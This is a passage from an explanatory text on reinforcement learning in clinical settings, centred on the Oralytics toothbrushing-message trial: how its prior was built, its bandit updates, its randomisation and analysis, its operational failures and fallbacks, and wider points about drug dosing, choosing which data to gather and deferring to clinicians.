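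The 30% estimate is the weak point. Retrospective studies cannot supply it, because a useless rule can produce the same odds ratio, and VASSPR should lower the estimate for any rule whose main effect is to start vasopressin earlier. If the true chance were 15%, the expected loss would be 0.25 points. Adopting the rule everywhere would also remove the comparison group, so the mistake could go undetected for years.

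In a trial built into routine care, half of the patients receive the new strategy from the first day, so fewer miss any benefit while it is being tested. VASSPR enrolled almost 4,000 patients in 18 months at a single health system. The Bottom Line criticises OVISS but supports testing a learned policy in real care with a person checking each decision, and recommends updating the learning method first.

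## Oralytics: learning during a clinical trial, with a fallback

A vasopressin trial needs thousands of patients because each patient supplies only one outcome, weeks after treatment. A reminder to brush one's teeth produces a result within hours and does little harm if it doesn't work, so an algorithm can keep learning from new results while the trial runs. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial of Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease.

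Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles joined the trial for 70 days each. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, or 140 times per person, the algorithm decided whether to send a message before the person's usual brushing time. The outcome was seconds of brushing minus any seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180.

### A prior from nine people

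The algorithm began with a small batch of records from a pilot study, covering 630 decisions for nine people over 35 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* how they turned these records into a prior.

The algorithm's model predicts the effect of a message, in seconds of brushing, as a weighted sum:

effect = β₁·(evening) + β₂·(recent brushing) + β₃·(recent messages) + β₄·(opened the app yesterday) + β₅

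The first and fourth features are 0 or 1. The second and third are averages over the past week, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers fitted a model to each pilot participant separately. If a feature's average effect was large compared with the noise, they set the prior mean and standard deviation to the effect's average and spread across the nine participants. Otherwise they set the mean to 0 and halved the standard deviation, so that it would take more data to move the estimate. For the effect of a message, only app use had a nonzero prior mean, which was 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of 56 seconds.

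The researchers made one exception, for β₅. Its pilot average was −57 seconds, which would mean that messages often made people brush less. They thought this implausible and set the prior mean to 0. This use of expert judgement is defensible with nine participants, but it changed the prior a great deal. For someone who had opened the app the day before, with the other features at 0, the pilot averages add up to an effect of about −5 seconds, whereas the prior predicts +53. The 53 was also uncertain, since the median across the nine people was only 21.

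### Ignoring the next state and sharing one model

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which picks each action for its immediate reward and does not model how the action changes the next state. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. The researchers expected delayed effects, because people tire of frequent messages. But they judged that 140 noisy decisions per person were too few to estimate transitions well, and errors in those estimates can do more harm than leaving transitions out.

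As a rough substitute, they subtracted a penalty from the reward when a message went to someone who had recently received many. The penalty applied to people who already brushed well if they had been sent a message at more than about 50% of recent decisions, and to everyone at more than about 80%.

All participants also shared one model. The pilot suggested a noise standard deviation of about 62 seconds per brushing session. If a person received messages at half of their 140 decisions over the trial, the effect estimated from that person's data alone would have a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. Pooling the records of 72 people would reduce it to about 1.2 seconds. But a pooled model cannot learn that two people in the same state respond differently.

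### One update with numbers

For the first weeks, the algorithm chose messages using the prior alone. After 15 people had joined, it began using a posterior, which it recalculated every Sunday morning from all the results so far.

The real update adjusts 15 coefficients at once, but a version with only β₅ shows how it works. The prior for β₅ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 17. Suppose the algorithm has seen 100 decisions in this state, half of them with a message, and people brushed 20 seconds longer on average after a message. The variance of that difference is 3,878 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 155, where 3,878 is the noise variance from the pilot. The weight on the new data is

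w = 17² / (17² + 155) = 0.65

The posterior mean is therefore 0.65 × 20 = 13 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 10. This is the same shrinkage formula as in the refugee case.

The algorithm then converts the posterior into a probability of sending a message. Ordinary Thompson sampling, the method on which it is based, would use the probability that the effect is positive. Oralytics instead averages a smooth curve over the posterior:

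ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 3·e^(−0.515x))

Here x is a possible effect in seconds. The curve stays between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example, the update raises the probability of a message from about 0.47 under the prior to about 0.71. The smooth curve also makes the probabilities more stable, so a repeat of the trial would produce similar ones.

### Randomising every decision

Oralytics ran as a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises each person's treatment. It measures the short-term effect of an action, here the difference a message makes to the next brushing session. Veeva's *Micro Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions* lists this effect as the primary aim and engagement with the app as a secondary one.

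The analysis must account for the message probabilities, because the algorithm sends messages more often when it predicts a larger benefit. Suppose a message raises brushing from 20 to 30 seconds in people who brush poorly and has no effect in people who already brush for 100 seconds. The algorithm sends messages at 80% of decisions for poor brushers and 20% for good ones, with 1,000 decisions in each group. Brushing then averages 44 seconds after a message and 84 seconds without one, so messages appear to reduce brushing by 40 seconds.

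Inverse probability weighting, as in the refugee case, corrects this. The averages become 65 and 60 seconds, and the difference of 5 seconds is the true average effect. Unlike hospital researchers, the Oralytics team had the exact probabilities. These were also kept between 0.2 and 0.8, so no result has a weight above 5, compared with the weights of 32,768 in the sepsis example.

A drawback of the limits is that the algorithm would still send messages at least 20% of the time in a given state, even if it became certain that they made people brush less in that state.

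This micro-randomised trial also cannot show whether people brush better with Oralytics than without it, because every participant had the app. Testing that requires a conventional randomised trial.

### Simulated participants before launch

The pilot was too small and too short to support a realistic simulation of a 70-day trial, so Trella and colleagues built simulated participants from an earlier study of 31 people who had used the same kind of toothbrush for 90 days. They took only the rate of app use from the pilot. Participants in the earlier study had received no messages, so the researchers had to assume how well messages worked. They made 12 versions of the simulation, with different assumptions about how large the effect was, how soon people tired of messages, and whether brushing habits changed over time.

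With the final settings, sharing one model across participants raised average brushing time by 0.4 to 1.2 seconds over separate models in all 12 versions. Daily updates did little better than weekly ones, so the Oralytics team chose weekly updates, which made the later statistical analysis easier. After the trial, the team repeated the comparison of pooled and separate models in a simulation based on the real participants. Pooling still did better, at 69.7 seconds against 69.4, but the difference is too small to matter for dental health.

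A phone could receive new decisions only when its owner opened the app, so every morning the system prepared a schedule for the full 70 days. It used current data for that day and the latest available data for the next two weeks. After those two weeks, it sent messages with a probability of 0.5.

### What went wrong

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible failures into three levels. Red failures harm participants or ruin data, for example if someone receives a message at every decision point for a week. Yellow failures stop the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy. Green failures need only documentation, so that analysts can account for them later. The researchers set each fallback in advance, because improvised changes would have made it unclear what the trial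 had tested.

| Failure | How often | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | Two outages, affecting 23 and 24 people | Use the last schedule stored on the phone |
| The algorithm could not read its database | Three times, affecting one, one and five people | Send messages with a probability of 0.5 |
| Data on app use was missing or unreadable | Eight days in total, one person each day | Store the record but do not learn from it |

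The fallbacks worked, but they did not cover the worst problems. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any messages scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another program had not waited for all the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. A separate engineering error spoiled the data of seven participants, so the analyses by Trella and colleagues cover 72 people instead of 79.

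MiWaves, a similar trial that sent messages to 122 young adults to help them reduce cannabis use, had a more worrying fault. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list was not updated, so one person received the decision meant for another. This kind of error hardly matters when the algorithm is only sending messages, but it could be fatal in a system that sets drug doses.

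### What the algorithm learned

Trella and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had actually learned by examining 16 states. For each state, they simulated the trial 500 times as if messages had no effect in that state, then compared the algorithm's estimates in those simulations with its estimates from the real trial.

In some states, the real estimates clearly differed from the simulated ones. Messages seemed to help in the evening when people had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when people had been brushing well, had received messages about 45% of the time and had opened the app. The prior had predicted the largest benefit for people who opened the app, so the new data apparently outweighed the pilot data. In a third state, the estimate rose steadily over the trial, but the simulations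 produced similar rises by chance, so the rise may not reflect learning.

This is moderate evidence. With 16 states, one or two could stand out by chance. The simulated participants also matched the real ones better on average than in individual sessions, where the typical error was 48 seconds. The paper leaves to separate work the main planned analysis of whether messages improved brushing overall.

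The algorithm decided whether to send a message but not when, so it could not learn to correct poor timing during the trial. Message times were set from the habits participants reported at the start. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined the 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a message and brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the message arrived. When the message came first, brushing followed an average of 2.2 hours later. The trial may therefore have underestimated the effect of well-timed messages.

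To fix this, the researchers estimate each person's brushing time from recent data and keep updating the estimate. The follow-up trial uses this method, and early results agree with their tests on past data and in simulation.

The follow-up is a conventional randomised trial with 230 participants. According to BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group gets the coaching. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027.

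### How much to trust the last trial

Warm-starting means starting a new algorithm from earlier records. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which researchers analyse the data from each deployment and use the results to start the next. They warn that participants may differ between deployments and that technology and habits can change within a few years.

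New data can correct a wide prior faster than a narrow one. Suppose the first trial estimated an effect with a standard error of 1.2 seconds from about 10,000 decisions. If the next algorithm uses that figure as its prior standard deviation, it will need about another 10,000 decisions before the new data count as much as the old. If the researchers widen it to 5 seconds, about 620 decisions are enough. Widening the prior wastes some information if nothing has changed, but it can prevent an outdated policy from staying in place for most of a trial.

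### Why doses are different

An algorithm like this one can try out messages because sending one and not sending one are both harmless, the result appears within hours, and a mistake is easy to reverse. Gazi and colleagues note that exploration still has limits, since annoyed users may delete the app. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require.

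With a drug, the 20% minimum would mean that each person receives the option the algorithm considers worse at least 28 times on average over 140 decisions. If each of those choices added a 1% risk of serious harm, about a quarter of patients would be harmed. Falling back on random choices would be just as unacceptable for insulin, because too high a dose can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. A dosing system would have to fall back on the hospital's usual protocol or on a clinician.

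Researchers can still randomise doses when clinicians consider both options reasonable, as the vasopressin trial did with its two thresholds. The usual first step is a much smaller trial. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning system for insulin dosing on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, without a control group. A trial this size can show that a system is workable on a ward, but it provides little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 16 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

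### Which new data are worth gathering

When we cannot tell from past records whether a policy is better than current practice, the most useful new data are those that could change the answer. The bounds from the sepsis benchmark suggest how to find them. Suppose current practice has a known survival rate of 77%. Under a new policy, 70% of patients survive without receiving a rarely used treatment. Another 10% receive rare treatment X and 4% receive rare treatment Y, but nobody knows how many of these patients survive. The policy's survival rate is then between 70% and 84%.

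A study of Y could not show whether the policy is better than current practice. If every patient given Y survived, the lower bound on the policy's survival rate would rise only to 74%, and if all of them died, the upper bound would fall only to 80%. A study of X could answer the question. If it showed that 80% to 90% of patients given X survive, the policy's survival rate would be between 78% and 83%, which is better than current practice. If it showed that 10% to 20% survive, the policy's rate would be between 71% and 76%, which is worse. About 200 patients given X would be enough to estimate a survival rate near 85% to within five points.

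The value of a study therefore depends on both how often the policy uses a treatment and how little is known about it. Such a study is ethical only if clinicians think X might be a good choice for these patients. If confounding is the main problem, recording a missing factor, such as how quickly doctors controlled an infection, may help more than adding patients.

### When to defer to a clinician

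While data is still being gathered, a system can hand uncertain cases to a person, as the robots that ask for help do. The algorithm's confidence alone is not enough to decide which cases to hand over, because the clinician may find the same ones hard.

Suppose an algorithm makes the right choice in 90% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones, while clinicians are right in 85% of common cases and 75% of unusual ones. If 80% of cases are common, the algorithm alone is right 84% of the time and clinicians alone are right 83% of the time. Handing only the unusual cases to clinicians raises this to 87%. But if clinicians were right in only 55% of unusual cases, handing those over would give worse results than using the algorithm alone.

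Past records don't reliably show where clinicians do better than the algorithm, because they lack the outcomes of the algorithm's choices and may be confounded. A trial could instead use micro-randomisation to determine, at each decision, whether the clinician sees the algorithm's advice, while leaving the dose to the clinician. This would suit outcomes that appear quickly, such as blood sugar over the next few hours. It would work less well for survival, which depends on many decisions. Clinicians might also remember earlier advice when none is shown.

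A study of this kind would measure the clinician and the algorithm together, as patients would experience them. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore advice, and that too many alerts or too much trust in a program can cause harm even when its predictions are accurate. He recommends recording how often clinicians override the advice and how long they take to respond. He also advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties in the reward, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.
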